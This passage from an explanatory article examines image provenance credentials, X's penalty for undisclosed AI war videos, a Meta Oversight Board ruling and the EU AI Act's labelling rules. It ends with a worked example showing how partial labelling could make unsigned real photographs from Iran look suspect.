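Alimardani told the Reuters Institute in spring 2026 that most phones don't sign pictures when they take them, most AI models don't add provenance to what they generate, and most platforms don't show such information to users. She concluded that provenance "isn't yet a factor" for the Iran war.

Exceptions include Google's Pixel 10, released in 2025, which signs photographs taken with its own camera app, and some professional cameras from Leica, Sony and Nikon, which have the technology built in. LinkedIn displays credentials on some pictures. But a picture keeps its credentials only if every step preserves them, from the camera through the editing program to the platform. In late July, Alimardani and Rigot were still calling on companies to build credentials into cameras and editing tools by default and to stop removing them on upload. In late 2026, a careful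 news organisation can use the system, but a viewer can't expect to find credentials on a picture from Iran.

### X's penalty for undisclosed AI videos

Platforms' rules mostly deal with fakes. In early March 2026, X announced that creators who posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without saying so would lose their share of advertising revenue for 90 days, and permanently if they did it again. The rule addresses a real motive, since a dramatic fake can earn money, but it doesn't cover still pictures or people outside the revenue programme.

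It also doesn't penalise false AI accusations. It would not have covered the heatmaps of the Niloofar Square photographs or ERFI's thread on the crowd in Tehran, although both could bring their authors as much attention as a fake.

The rule might hurt someone who posts real footage. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said the company would find violations through Community Notes and through traces that AI tools leave in a file. At least one note has labeled a genuine Netanyahu video fake, and a program that merely sharpens a real recording can also leave AI traces. Nobody seems to have reported X withholding money over real footage for either reason, but a creator who relied on that income would want a quick way to appeal.

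### The Oversight Board's decision

In March 2026, Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta funds and which reviews its content decisions, ruled that an AI-generated video on Facebook should have carried a prominent warning that it was AI-generated. The video supposedly showed destruction in the Israeli city of Haifa during the June 2025 war, and Meta had left it up without a label. The board urged Meta to label such material much more consistently and to make better use of provenance standards.

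A label on the Haifa video would have protected viewers from that fake, but it would have helped people who filmed real damage in Haifa only by discrediting a video that competed with theirs. The advice on provenance is more promising for real footage, provided that Meta also keeps and displays camera signatures. If Meta used the provenance standard only to find AI, it would ignore the part of the record that supports real pictures.

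Labels can cast doubt on real images. In 2024, photographers complained that Meta was labeling real photographs "Made with AI" when they had only retouched them. Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which is less misleading, but a viewer who is already suspicious may read it the same way.

Alexios Mantzarlis, who studies digital deception, told the Reuters Institute that platforms should label or remove deceptive fakes and stop recommending obvious AI propaganda to everyone. This would at least reserve the strongest warnings for pictures that people might mistake for evidence, but someone would still have to decide correctly which pictures are fake.

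### The EU AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide image, audio or video generators to mark the output in a form that software can read. It also requires anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial, with lighter requirements for obvious satire and fiction. The disclosure rule doesn't apply to people acting in a purely private capacity, which leaves out many of the users who spread war fakes.

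Both duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, almost four months after the heavy fighting stopped. In May, negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament agreed to postpone the duty to add machine-readable marks until 2 December for generators already on the market. The extension didn't cover the duty to disclose deepfakes.

The act doesn't require cameras to sign real photographs or platforms to preserve the signatures. It also has no penalty for calling a real photograph fake, and it would be hard to write one that punished liars without frightening people who made honest mistakes. The arrests in the Gulf show how governments can abuse rules against "misleading" claims about footage.

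The act doesn't require generators to mark a retouched photograph if they only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the picture. Brightening a photograph would probably qualify for this exemption. The sharpened picture of the American pilot in Kuwait is a harder case, because the software added detail that wasn't in the original.

### Could partial labelling make real footage look suspect?

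Whether labels help real footage depends on which pictures get them. If platforms correctly label some AI pictures, the unlabelled pictures become more likely to be real. In a feed with 900 real pictures and 100 fakes, labelling 60 of the fakes leaves 940 unlabelled pictures, of which 96% are real, up from 90%. But viewers may also trust the 40 unlabelled fakes.

Labeling real pictures has the opposite effect on the unlabeled ones. This table uses the same invented feed and assumes that no fake is signed.

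| Share of real pictures with credentials | Real pictures without them | Fakes without them | Chance that a picture without them is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 810 | 100 | 89% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 82% |
| 90% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 99% | 9 | 100 | 8% |

Few photographers sign their pictures today, so a missing signature is almost no evidence of fakery. If nearly every honest photographer signed, a missing signature would become a good reason for suspicion, and real pictures without one would be much harder to defend. Many of these would come from people with old phones, or from witnesses who had removed the data for their own safety.

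Viewers could avoid much of this mistake by comparing an unsigned picture with others from the same country. Even if 90% of real pictures worldwide had credentials, perhaps only 5% of real pictures from a country under a blackout would. With the same proportion of fakes as in the table, an unsigned picture from that country would have about a 90% chance of being real, rather than 47%. Software could help by describing such a picture as having no provenance information, without a warning colour or the word "unverified". For a photograph like those of blood on the pavement in Shiraz, it might add that people in Iran have good reason to leave the information out.
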